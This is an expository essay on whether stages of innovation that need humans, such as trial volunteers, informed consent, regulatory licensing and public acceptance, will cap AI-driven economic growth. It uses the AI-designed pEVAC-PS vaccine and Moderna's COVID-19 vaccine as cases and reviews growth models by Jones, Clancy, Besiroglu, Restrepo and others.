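# Must Some Stages of Innovation Stay Human? Human Subjects, Consent, Political Approval and Public Acceptance as Limits on AI-Driven Progress

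## What it means for a stage of innovation to need a human

Innovation is the process of bringing an idea into common use. Someone has to think of a product, design it, test it, get permission to sell it, make it in quantity and find people willing to take it. Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of this work faster than people do. How much it speeds up the whole process depends on the steps it doesn't do, and some economists expect those steps to determine the overall speed. The steps most likely to do so include those that need people because of who they are rather than what they can do, such as volunteers in a drug trial, patients who consent to an operation, officials who grant licences and customers who can refuse a product.

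A human-required stage is a step that counts as done only if a human takes part, whether as a subject, as someone who consents to it or authorises it, or as a willing user. Such a stage may or may not be a bottleneck, which is a step that limits the output of the whole process however fast the other steps become. For example, a required signature that takes a minute delays the process very little.

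### From a computer design to an arm

Vaccines are a good test case because software did much of the work of inventing one of them, pEVAC-PS. It is a DNA vaccine against the sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. A team at Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax gathered the known genetic sequences of these viruses and used machine learning to design an antigen, the part of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise, with features common to the whole group. No earlier vaccine given to people had an active component that came entirely from computer simulations, according to the University of Cambridge's *New universal vaccine technology could protect us from future virus outbreaks*.

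Testing the vaccine in people went slowly. A research ethics committee approved the first trial on 29 September 2021, and the first volunteer was due to receive a dose on 14 December, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge coronavirus vaccine enters clinical trial* (2021). The investigators wanted 36 healthy adults and planned to finish recruiting by May 2022. The trial's public registration shows that they finished in September 2023, with 39 (ISRCTN's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine*). Each volunteer was to take two doses a month apart, keep a symptom diary and attend up to 11 visits over six months or longer. The entry rules probably caused some of the delay. At first the investigators accepted only people with no evidence of past infection with the COVID-19 virus, and such people became rarer in Britain with every wave. In July 2023 the registration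 was updated to allow volunteers whose infection was more than 180 days old and to include a second site.

Results released in June 2026 showed that the vaccine was safe, but Neil Mabbott, an immunologist at the University of Edinburgh, called the immune responses modest in Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026) and judged a universal vaccine to be still a few years away. The next trial is to include more than 200 people, according to Q Radio's *New AI-designed vaccine could prevent pandemics and save millions of lives*. Some of the delay comes from a need for money rather than people. Clinical Research News' *DIOSynVax Advances Broadly Protective Vaccine Platform with Phase 1 Proof of Concept* (2026) reported that DIOSynVax's next priority, a flu vaccine meant to last several seasons, has finished its animal tests but needs funding before it can be manufactured.

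In an emergency, the same process can go much faster. The American company Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, according to Gigafact's *Did Moderna design its COVID-19 vaccine in two days*. The main trial began in July and enrolled about 30,000 people. Its main result, 94.1 per cent efficacy, was based on 196 cases of the disease, according to a position paper by German and Austrian allergy societies (*Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*). The investigators had to wait for those participants to fall ill. Moderna counts 11 months from sequence to emergency authorisation in the United States. Earlier work also helped, since more than 2,000 volunteers had already taken part in nine trials of the company's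 previous mRNA vaccines.

### Ability and status

People work at every stage of innovation, for two different reasons. Some steps need a person's ability, because no machine yet does the job well enough. Others need a person's status, because it matters that whoever takes part is a human being, a particular person, or the holder of a certain office. A step needs a person's status if it would still be incomplete after a machine had performed the task perfectly.

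| Step | What people do | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the antigen | Choose the target, check the software's proposals | Ability |
| Animal tests and manufacture | Run laboratories and factories | Ability |
| Ethics review | Weigh the risks, then permit or forbid the trial | Ability for the weighing, status for the permission |
| Enrolment | Agree to take part | Status |
| Dosing and follow-up | Receive the vaccine and respond to it | Status |
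| Analysis | Measure antibodies, compare groups | Ability |
| Authorisation | Check the evidence, then license the product | Ability for the checking, status for the licence |
| Uptake | Accept the vaccine or refuse it | Status |

The mixed rows matter most in practice. When the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed Moderna's vaccine, its memorandum (FDA (2020)) listed the reviewers by name, including specialists in manufacturing, labelling, drug safety and data integrity. Software may come to do most of that checking better than they can, but it would gain the power to license a vaccine only if someone who holds that power gave it to the software.

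So better AI removes a need for ability but not a need for status. In the standard example, chess grew more popular after computers had surpassed every human player, because spectators cared who was playing as well as how good the moves were (Susskind, *What will remain for people to do*). The economist Daniel Susskind also warns against assuming that status matters in every job. Many customers who once dealt with accountants and shop assistants face to face turned out to want a finished tax return or a bag of groceries rather than the human contact. A need for status can also lapse, as when a legislature repeals the rule that a doctor must sign or patients stop caring who reads the scan. AI may prompt such a change by performing well, but people are the ones who drop the requirement.

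### Four kinds of human-required stage

The first volunteers for pEVAC-PS were human subjects, meaning people whom researchers study directly or through their data. In this case, researchers studied the volunteers' bodies. People are also human subjects when researchers study their behaviour, as when a government tries a new benefit rule in a few towns to see how residents respond.

They were also givers of consent. Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in something after understanding what it involves. Here it involved side effects that nobody yet knew and, as the registration told volunteers plainly, no known benefit to themselves. The two roles usually fall to the same person, but they can come apart. A historian of medicine may study patients who never agreed to anything, and someone who consents to a routine operation is nobody's research subject. (The law also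 lets others decide for some people, such as young children.)

Another kind is the holders of public authority: ethics committees, regulators, judges, ministers, and voters when they elect or decide. Beyond any expertise they have, they give a decision legitimacy, meaning that the people bound by it have reason to accept it because of who made it and how.

The last group is users, who may refuse the product. Moderna had delivered more than 45 million vaccine doses to the US government by late February 2021, according to its testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021), but each dose still needed someone willing to take it. Unlike trial volunteers, users can refuse without understanding the product or giving a reason, and a firm can lose its market when thousands of people individually decide not to use what it makes. These users are often not the final consumers. For example,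 a hospital can decline to buy a machine that its patients would accept.

### Four senses of "must"

People who say a stage of innovation must stay human can mean at least four things, and many disagreements about AI come from switching between these meanings.

One kind of need is logical, because a substitute would not be the same thing. If a program agrees to surgery on a patient's behalf, the patient has not consented, even if the operation goes ahead and is what the patient would have chosen. No advance in AI changes this, though people might stop insisting on consent and accept a good prediction of it instead.

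A stage can also need a human in a practical sense, because no substitute works yet. Most of the case for human subjects in drug trials is of this kind. Investigators test vaccines in people because animals and computer models don't show reliably enough how a vaccine acts in people. A sufficiently accurate model would weaken the case. In Clancy and Besiroglu, *The Great Inflection*, a debate published in 2023, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu suggests that AI could reduce the need for some trials by predicting toxicity and making better use of earlier results. The need for human subjects is therefore the least secure of the four kinds, since other sources might one day provide the information that now comes from their bodies.

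"Must" can also refer to a legal requirement. Moderna could not sell its vaccine in the United States without the FDA's permission, however strong the evidence. A legal requirement can remain after the practical reasons for it are gone, or be lifted suddenly while they still hold.

Finally, a stage can need a human in a moral sense, meaning that a human ought to do it even if a machine would do it well and the law would allow it. Susskind argues that if people who object to using a machine give any weight to results, some level of machine performance will be good enough to outweigh their objection. If they object only to how the task is done, better results do not answer the objection, though Susskind expects even these people to waver as the results improve.

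One sentence can combine two of these senses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that societies "probably will not (and should not)" allow experiments on people and organisations to multiply rapidly for the sake of AI development. Evidence could refute the forecast that societies will not allow this, but the moral claim that they should not would still stand.

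### How a slow step holds back a fast process

One reason a few unautomated steps might matter so much is the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Activities whose productivity hardly rises tend to take a growing share of cost and so hold back overall growth. For example, factories make televisions with far less labour than they once did, while a teacher still teaches one class at a time. Schools still have to pay enough to stop teachers leaving for other work, so lessons become more expensive relative to televisions. Families and governments keep buying lessons because a television is a poor substitute, so teaching takes up more and more of their spending. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, describes an imaginary economy that produces only opinion articles and buildings, in which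 AI that made the writing a hundred times faster might do no more than double the economy's size. The equivalent in medicine would be designing drugs for almost nothing and spending nearly all the money on trials.

Under Amdahl's law, speeding up part of a process cannot cut the total time below the time taken by the rest. The rule comes from the computer architect Gene Amdahl's work on machines with many processors. If a journey takes one hour in the air and three hours getting to, through and away from airports, an aircraft that flew instantly would cut the trip from four hours to three, and no further work on aircraft could shorten it. Moderna's vaccine took 342 days from the publication of the sequence to the end of the FDA's review on 18 December 2020, and the design took two of those days. Instant design would have saved less than one per cent of the total and left the 277 days from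 the first human dose onwards unchanged. The law limits latency, the time one project takes to pass through a stage, but not throughput, the number of projects that pass in a given time. A hundred vaccines could be in trials at once if enough volunteers came forward.

### What hangs on the answer

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy vary widely. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2 per cent to US output over ten years with others' suggestion that world output might grow by more than 30 per cent a year. The higher forecasts usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that could do all economically valuable work if given suitable machines. Under this definition, AGI leaves no need for human ability, but it remains unsettled whether being a trial subject or giving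 consent is "work" that a machine could do.

The high forecasts are of explosive growth, meaning economic growth at about ten times the past century's rate for a decade or more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, compare such an acceleration to the Industrial Revolution and list regulation and production bottlenecks among nine arguments against expecting it. Income per person grew by roughly 2 per cent a year over the twentieth century. In a debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy calculated that ten years of growth at 20 per cent would equal about ninety years of progress at the old rate. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

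If the stages that need a human limit the pace of innovation as a whole, AI will change the world over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect; otherwise, the change might take only years. The difference has practical consequences for people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, who had to wait for a new vaccine in 2026 during an outbreak of an Ebola strain that existing vaccines do not cover.

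There are three positions on this question. The first is that stages requiring humans, along with other steps that are hard to automate, will keep innovation near its familiar pace. The second is that little will limit growth once sufficiently general AI can work through robots, because there will be enormous incentives to remove whatever is still slow. The third is that some stages ought to stay human even if that slows innovation. The third is compatible with either of the others, since a person may expect AI to eliminate the human stages and see that as a reason to defend them.

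## The case that human stages will limit the whole

The economist Charles Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to have only a modest effect on growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). He starts from the fact that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, and that electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change that rate for long. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

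In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that production depends on weak links, which are slow-improving tasks that everything else needs. In research, for example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A stage such as consent or political approval, which requires a person's status, could be an especially stubborn weak link because better software does not remove that requirement. How much such stages hold back the rest depends on their share of the work, how far other stages can compensate for them, and whether people freed from other work can help.

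### Research as a set of tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe the production of new ideas as a large set of tasks, such as obtaining data, solving equations, sequencing genomes and running experiments. They ask what happens when machines take over some of these tasks. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If it is above 1, plentiful machines can replace scarce researchers, and incomes in the model explode as machines accumulate, even without further automation. This is one reason they treat an elasticity below 1 as the natural case. The scarce input, in this case people, then largely determines how many new ideas are produced.

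With an elasticity below 1, a single wave of automation leaves researchers with fewer tasks to cover, so ideas arrive faster for a while. Growth later returns to its old rate unless past ideas make new ones much easier to find. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the same researchers concentrate on an ever smaller set, and growth can stay steady at a higher rate. The model produces an explosion only when machines do every task, so that more ideas lead to more machines, which produce more ideas.

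Even a superintelligent machine might face bottlenecks. Aghion and colleagues note that computation has become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient because the laws of thermodynamics limit them. If production needs both, the one that improves more slowly limits growth more. Their case for slow growth therefore does not depend entirely on people, since some of the weak links in innovation could be physical.

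In an appendix they consider a process much closer to the vaccine trials, in which machines do the first step of each innovation and people must do the second. Faster machines bring forward the next innovation, which displaces the last one sooner, so firms earn less from paying for the human step. In the extreme case, where innovations follow one another instantly, firms stop paying for the human step and growth tapers off. A human stage could therefore hurt growth more than a simple cap on the pace of innovation would. But this result assumes that private profits pay for the human step, and it would be weaker if a government funded trials directly.

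### Automating half the tasks

Matt Clancy gives a simple example of this model in his debate with Tamay Besiroglu. He supposes that inventors must complete all of an enormous number of tasks to produce growth of 2 per cent a year. Machines then take over half the tasks and do them almost instantly. If the people who used to do those tasks stay idle, progress is no faster than before, because the other half takes just as long. If they retrain for the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has twice as many workers and takes half the time, so progress is twice as fast.

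Clancy uses the same example to explain why growth stayed steady through a century of automation. He assumes innovation gets harder, so each task needs 1 per cent more hours every year. Automating 1 per cent of tasks a year frees just enough people to supply those hours. On this account, explosive growth requires either much faster automation or machines that can do everything. Besiroglu expects automation to speed up that much, and thinks vast numbers of digital workers could partly make up for scarce human ones.

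### How high the ceiling is

Clancy's example allows no substitution between tasks, since extra work on one is useless without the others. In practice, one stage of innovation can usually substitute a little for another. For example, a company whose software picks better drug candidates needs fewer trials for each successful drug. Allowing for some substitution gives a general formula for the most that automation could achieve.

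Suppose that innovation consists of many equally important tasks, that x is the amount of work that goes into each one, and that s is the elasticity of substitution between them, which lies between 0 and 1. The standard formula for output is:

Output = (average of x^(−k))^(−1/k), where k = (1 − s)/s

Because the power −k is negative, scarce tasks, those with little work, dominate the average, while a task with a huge amount of work adds almost nothing to it. At the start, x is 1 for every task, so output is 1.

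Now let machines do unlimited work on every task except a share h that stays human. The automated tasks drop out of the average. If workers cannot move, x is still 1 for the human tasks, so the average is h and output rises to:

h^(−s/(1−s))

If the displaced workers can move, they spread themselves over the human tasks, and each of those tasks gets 1/h times as much work as before. Output is then higher by a further factor of 1/h:

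h^(−1/(1−s))

The table shows how many times its starting level output can reach.

| Share of tasks that stay human (h) | Elasticity (s) | Ceiling if workers can move | Ceiling if workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 16 | 4 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 25% | close to 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 720 | 7.2 |
| 1% | close to 0 | 100 | 1 |

A ceiling of 1 means no gain. When s is close to 0 and workers can move, the ceiling is 1/h, the same limit Amdahl's law sets when a share h of a job's time cannot be shortened. In Clancy's example, h is one half, so the ceiling is 2 if workers can move and 1 if they can't.

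Some of these ceilings would still allow a decade of explosive growth. At 20 per cent a year, output would multiply about 6.2 times in ten years, which is below a ceiling of 16 but above a ceiling of 4. Besiroglu estimates that output could rise 10 to 100 times with a quarter of tasks left to people. If workers can move between tasks, that estimate fits an elasticity between about 0.4 and 0.7. So even if a quarter of tasks stay human, a sceptic of explosive growth still has to argue that the elasticity is low or that workers will be unable to move.

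The ceilings look lower when they apply to research alone, because they then limit how fast ideas arrive. If an economy growing at 2 per cent a year suddenly produced ideas four times as fast, it would grow at about 8 per cent at first and then slow as ideas became harder to find. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti assume in their model that ideas get harder to find quite quickly. At that rate, if nothing else changed, a sixteenfold rise in research output would eventually make the stock of ideas only about two and a half times larger than it would otherwise be.

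Workers are harder to move into a stage that requires a particular medical or legal status. A chemist who loses a job to AI can volunteer for a vaccine trial, but cannot stand in for the patients that a rare-disease trial needs. The chemist also cannot license a drug without an appointment from the regulator, or consent on behalf of somebody else. Some movement is possible, because an agency can hire more reviewers, and investigators can recruit in more towns. Still, the lower ceiling is probably the better guide for stages that depend on particular people.

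### Seventy years of automation

Since the formula works for any elasticity below 1, economists need data to tell which ceiling is realistic. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) examined how automation has contributed to American growth since 1950. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how automated each task was in successive years. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Growth did not speed up as a result, which is perhaps the best single piece of evidence for the sceptical view.

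They also calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken on no new tasks, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. (Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantity of labour and equipment doesn't explain.) Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, but the economy would have gained little from this if machines had done only their 1950 tasks. Weak links therefore did constrain growth, but businesses kept finding ways to automate them.

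The 87 per cent figure depends on an assumed elasticity of 0.3, and would fall to 57 per cent if the elasticity were 0.1. The estimates of past automation matter even more. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the calculation shows only that machines improved at least 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of at least 3.6.

Jones and Tonetti use the same elasticity of 0.3 to work out how much unlimited AI in part of today's economy would raise output. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US output, and an infinite supply of it would raise output by less than 1 per cent. AI that did all cognitive work infinitely well, replacing labour that now accounts for a third of output, would raise it by less than 20 per cent. This second figure assumes that the displaced workers do nothing else. If they moved to the remaining jobs and doubled the labour available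 there, the gain would be about 48 per cent, still far from explosive.

Jones presented updated longer-term projections in May 2026. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises to only about 2.6 per cent a year by 2060, when incomes are 15 per cent higher than on the old trend. The income figure was 19 per cent in the January version of the paper and 13 per cent in the March version, and both versions label the numbers as preliminary. In a second scenario, where all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040.

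The March version also compares futures in which machines can eventually do every task with futures in which about 3 per cent of tasks stay human for good. In the slower scenario, this makes no visible difference for 75 years, because growth is held back by the time automation takes. In the faster scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060, according to the model's equations, unless some essential tasks stay human. If some do, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which the two economists assume people get better at their work. They say they based that rate on introspection.

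A permanent need for people matters most if AI turns out to be very powerful. A forecast of modest growth over the next few decades does not depend on such a need, and finding growth still modest in 2040 would not show that consent or political approval was the cause.

### The cost of learning from people

Some weak links are slow because the missing knowledge has to come from people. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, since better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data, but that took more than two decades. Unlike a lost chess game, a driving error can kill someone, so developers could expand each round of driving only a little beyond the last.

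Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the most valuable new knowledge to require experiments on people or organisations, in fields from medicine to economic policy. They argue that the social costs of these experiments put hard limits on how fast anyone can learn, and that more computing power does not reduce those costs. Learning in parallel has limits too. Organisations leave much of what they know unwritten and may refuse to share data with AI companies, so an AI system might have to learn the same kind of work separately in each industry or even each firm.

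Their moral claim is that societies should not let such experiments multiply rapidly for the sake of AI. This would be a reason to keep the limit even if governments were willing to remove it.

"Hard" seems too strong for a limit of this kind, because the risks people accept depend on what they expect to gain. Volunteers filled Moderna's main vaccine trial during a pandemic, when the benefits of a quick answer were obvious. The history of self-driving cars is ambiguous evidence, because driving was technically difficult as well as dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not separate the delay caused by caution from the time engineers would have needed anyway. Their argument is more convincing for a new drug or a benefit reform, where the effect on people is what investigators want to find out.

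### Checking what machines do

AI may also create a new need for people. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that when machines can do most tasks cheaply, the scarce input will be people who can check the results and take responsibility for them. Computing power lowers the cost of doing a task, but the cost of checking it depends on human time and experience. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a user can check in seconds. The work of an agent that runs a project for months costs far more to check.

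They call verification the ultimate weak link and suggest that even if AI did 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent of essential human oversight would prevent explosive growth. A small human share alone does not support that conclusion. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and workers who can change tasks, a 1 per cent share still allows output to rise ten thousandfold. The human share would prevent any gain only if nothing could make up for missing oversight and no workers could move into it.

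Catalini and colleagues give a reason to think verifiers will be hard to find. Experts acquire their judgement by doing junior work, which firms automate first. They cite research showing a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. If fewer people start in junior jobs, fewer will be able to check a machine's work in twenty years. They argue that using AI to check AI is risky because the two tend to share blind spots. For these reasons they reject the economist Pascual Restrepo's conclusion that growth could eventually depend on computing power alone.

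However, a firm can often skip this kind of checking, unlike a patient's consent or a regulator's licence. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to do so when they can keep the profits and leave others to bear much of the risk. Measured output could then grow explosively even if much of it was useless or harmful. In that case, verification would limit how much people benefited from AI, but would slow production only where courts, insurers or customers insisted on it.

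### Many small obstacles

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI's progress from task to task, though he does not think any one weak link would be enough to prevent explosive growth. Robots may lag behind software, and AI may have to learn some jobs as an apprentice, at human speed, because nobody has recorded how to do them. Crops take a season to grow. Medical researchers have to wait for diseases to progress, builders need planning permission and drug companies need trials. People may pay to see human performers or insist that humans keep the final say in politics and the courts. Clancy expects governments to update their rules for a world with AGI, but only at the pace of democratic politics.

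One product, such as a new vaccine, often faces several of these obstacles in turn, so their effects add up. They also add up across the economy through the Baumol effect, in which industries that automate easily shrink as a share of spending unless people want much more of what they make. Clancy suggests that by the time reformers have cleared most of the obstacles, the activities that AI helps least may make up a large part of the economy.

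Suppose explosive growth required removing twenty obstacles, each with a 90 per cent chance of disappearing within ten years. If the chances were independent, all twenty would disappear only about 12 per cent of the time. The argument's main weakness is that they may well not be independent. A robot with good enough hands for one trade might be able to do many others, and a legislature can change several rules at once.

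Clancy is also wary of using economic models to forecast conditions far outside experience. He raises this concern about predictions of explosive growth, but it applies equally to a model that predicts 2.6 per cent growth in 2060.

### Which tasks stay human

These models cannot be used to predict which tasks will stay human, because their builders assume an answer and work out what follows. Jones and Tonetti, for example, assumed that machines never learn to do 3 per cent of tasks. They chose that figure to illustrate one possible future and did not estimate it from data. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) instead assumes that tasks accumulate data as firms put more capital into them. In its model, automation keeps spreading towards every task even though the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. A low elasticity of substitution therefore makes the remaining human tasks more important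 without ensuring that they stay human.

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and playing professional sport. These examples combine limits on what machines can do with limits on what people want them to do. A good enough robot could rewire the building, but spectators might not want to watch it play football. Their model treats both as tasks at which machines are not yet productive, so it can't represent a task that people refuse to hand over even when a machine performs it perfectly.

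*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a reply to a later version of the work, accepts the framework but disputes its list of weak links. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical human workers by about 2030, after which the remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy. On that assumption, Bayesian Investor thinks Jones's model would give growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. People might still be needed for dementia care or sport, but the reply treats such work as unnecessary for growth.

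That answer does not apply to medicine, where a new drug cannot reach patients without volunteers, a licence and people willing to take it. No one in this debate has estimated how much of innovation consists of steps like these. The ceiling depends heavily on that share. With an elasticity of 0.3 and workers who can move, it is about 7 if such steps make up a quarter of the tasks and about 720 if they make up one per cent.

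## The case that general AI and robots will leave little that limits growth

The share of innovation that has to stay human matters as much to people who expect very fast growth as it does to sceptics. In his debate with Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu accepts that some tasks may resist automation but argues that a few such tasks would not hold growth down. He thinks a sceptic has to show that AI cannot do about 25 per cent of tasks or more.

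Besiroglu starts from how quickly firms could add digital workers. If AI can do three quarters of all tasks, he reckons that the economy might need ten times as many digital workers to get the same benefit as doubling every human input. That is a poor return, but digital workers run on chips, so firms can add more of them by buying more chips. He expects their numbers to grow at least tenfold.

He also expects much of the effort to automate to go into the remaining human tasks, because the Baumol effect makes them relatively expensive and so more profitable to automate. If robots lag behind software, for example, manufactured goods will stay expensive while design and legal advice become cheap, so investors will put money into robots. Automating the last tasks would bring the largest jumps in output, because they had been holding back everything else.

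Clancy replies that rising wages gave firms the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, yet growth stayed steady. Besiroglu answers that each past machine took over a small part of production, and engineers had to redesign the surrounding work every time. An AI that could do whatever a person can might take on many tasks at once, and its developers could improve it largely by adding computing power.

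His answer is convincing for tasks that need a person's ability. But when a stage needs a person's status, the reward goes to whoever persuades a legislature, a regulator or the public to change the requirement, not to whoever builds a better machine.

Besiroglu proposes a test for whether a scarce resource will limit growth. The resource must be vital to the economy, very hard to replace even with advanced technology, and so scarce that great effort could not increase its supply about tenfold. He had materials such as rare earth metals in mind, but the test also applies to human stages of innovation. Trial volunteers probably don't meet the supply condition, since investigators can recruit many more of them. A particular patient's consent cannot be replaced or multiplied, but the economy as a whole can grow without it. Human stages meet the conditions more easily if the question is only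 about progress in medicine.

### Preferences and regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that people's preference for human-made goods and services could prevent explosive growth. They guess that people would value 5 to 10 per cent of today's tasks only if a human did them. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, output could still rise by a factor of about 1,000 to 10,000.

On more pessimistic assumptions, a quarter of tasks stay human and the elasticity is one third. Output then rises eightfold if displaced workers can move into the human tasks, and twofold if they cannot. An eightfold rise means growth of about 23 per cent a year if it takes ten years, but about 5 per cent if it takes forty. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as the final share of human tasks. Elsewhere in the review, when discussing AI too unreliable to work unsupervised, Erdil and Besiroglu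 concede that the same two values could plausibly block explosive growth.

Their 5 to 10 per cent is a judgement about finished goods and services, not stages of innovation. A shortage of trial volunteers can delay a new drug, whereas a listener who insists on a human pianist does not stop anyone from building a power station.

The review gives another answer to the argument from preferences. Energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively even if consumers' tastes held down measured output. AI systems that owned property might also buy things without caring who made them. This answer is relevant to concerns about a sudden shift in power, but it does little to show that patients would get new treatments sooner.

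Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. The cost of training a given AI system falls by roughly 60 per cent a year, according to Besiroglu, so a government trying to prevent the use of powerful AI would eventually have to monitor a very large number of people. Governments also want AI for military reasons. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI rules to work about as well as nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

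Their historical example is England's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left despite a ban on emigration. Parliament eventually repealed the restrictions. But English manufacturers had always been free to use the machines. Rules that require trials or a doctor's signature restrict use at home and are easier to enforce. Cheap AI training might let a small firm design a drug in secret, but the firm could not secretly sell it through every pharmacy in the country.

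The remaining argument, from incentives, is that no government will forgo a tenfold rise in output for long. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that there are few historical tests of this, because hardly any technology has had the potential to raise output so much. The incentive to drop any single rule may also be much weaker. Dropping a consent requirement, for example, gains only what that requirement holds back, which is usually far less than the total benefit of AI.

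Overall, they put explosive growth this century at about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do nearly all work, and call estimates below 20 per cent unreasonably low. One reason is that an intelligence powerful enough to get around one technical obstacle would probably get around others. But a breakthrough in robotics would be much weaker evidence that patients will give up their right to refuse.

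### When computing power takes over

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo describes an economy in which some work stays human permanently without slowing growth. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do what one person does, in every kind of work, with a finite amount of computing power. He also assumes that the total supply of computing power grows without limit.

He then divides work into two kinds:

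- **Bottleneck work** is work that growth cannot do without. Output can grow forever only if the amount of this work also grows forever, or if one more unit of it becomes endlessly more valuable. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science.
- **Supplementary work** can stay at a fixed amount while output grows forever, without its value rising beyond some limit. His examples include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges.

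Under this definition, bottleneck work does not have to currently limit anything, and it remains bottleneck work even after machines do it in abundance.

Restrepo proves that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. Suppose people alone produced energy while machines did everything else. As computing power grew, the machines would make more and more of everything except energy. An extra unit of energy would become so valuable that it would be worth using computers to produce it, however much computing power that took, provided the amount was finite.

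If all work is bottleneck work, his production equation in the long run is:

Output = A × (Q + sum of c × H over all skills)

Here Q is the computing power available, H is the number of people with a given skill, and c is the computing power needed to replace one of them in their most demanding task. A is the output that one unit of computing power produces. If some supplementary work is still done only by people, the formula has another term for its value, which has an upper limit.

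Growth no longer depends on people because the equation adds computing power to labour. Suppose A equals 1 and there are 100 workers, each worth one unit of computing power. With 100 units of computing power, output is 200. If computing power rises to 10,000 units and the number of workers stays the same, output rises to 10,100 and the workers' share of it falls from half to about 1 per cent. In the long run, output grows at the same rate as computing power.

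Growth is faster still if machines also do research. In this version of the model, output grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as computing power, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that implies 1/β is about 0.32. If computing power grew by 20 per cent a year, output would then grow by about 26 per cent. Restrepo finds that output does not explode to infinity, because computing power would have to explode as well.

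This extension assumes that computers can do every scientific task at a finite cost. In medicine, they would have to provide what investigators now learn from volunteers, perhaps by simulating patients. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from the research group Epoch AI, likewise links computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do. According to its documentation, it treats consumer demand simply and leaves out differences in people's preferences. Neither model was built to represent someone who refuses an AI service on principle.

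### Therapy and consent

Restrepo anticipates the objection that some work needs a human touch. He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best in the world, was available at any hour, knew the patient perfectly and never tired. He also asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked warmth. He thinks enough computing power can make up for whatever a machine lacks, so social work would require a large but finite amount of it.

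This is plausible for therapy because most patients go to a therapist to get better. Some would still prefer a person, but a large enough improvement in results gives them a reason to switch.

More computing power can improve a prediction of what a patient would choose, but it cannot turn that prediction into the patient's consent, or an assessment of a drug into a licence. In Restrepo's terms, these stages would require infinite computing power.

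The need for human subjects and willing users is more like the case of therapy, because computing power might one day replace some trials and improve products enough that many reluctant customers would accept them.

A single essential task that no amount of computing power can perform is enough to overturn Restrepo's conclusions. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) shows this using physical work as the example. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people do without effort, such as walking or picking things up, are often harder for computers than algebra. If people must always perform one essential physical task, their share of income settles at a positive level instead of falling to zero.

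The effect on growth depends on how well other work can substitute for the human task. Bara assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures this, is exactly 1. In that case, if physical and cognitive work count equally and workers do not become more numerous or productive, growth in computing power of 20 per cent a year raises output by only 10 per cent a year. With an elasticity below 1, output would approach a ceiling. Economists have not settled the value of this elasticity, so a task that cannot be automated at any cost might halve growth or end it.

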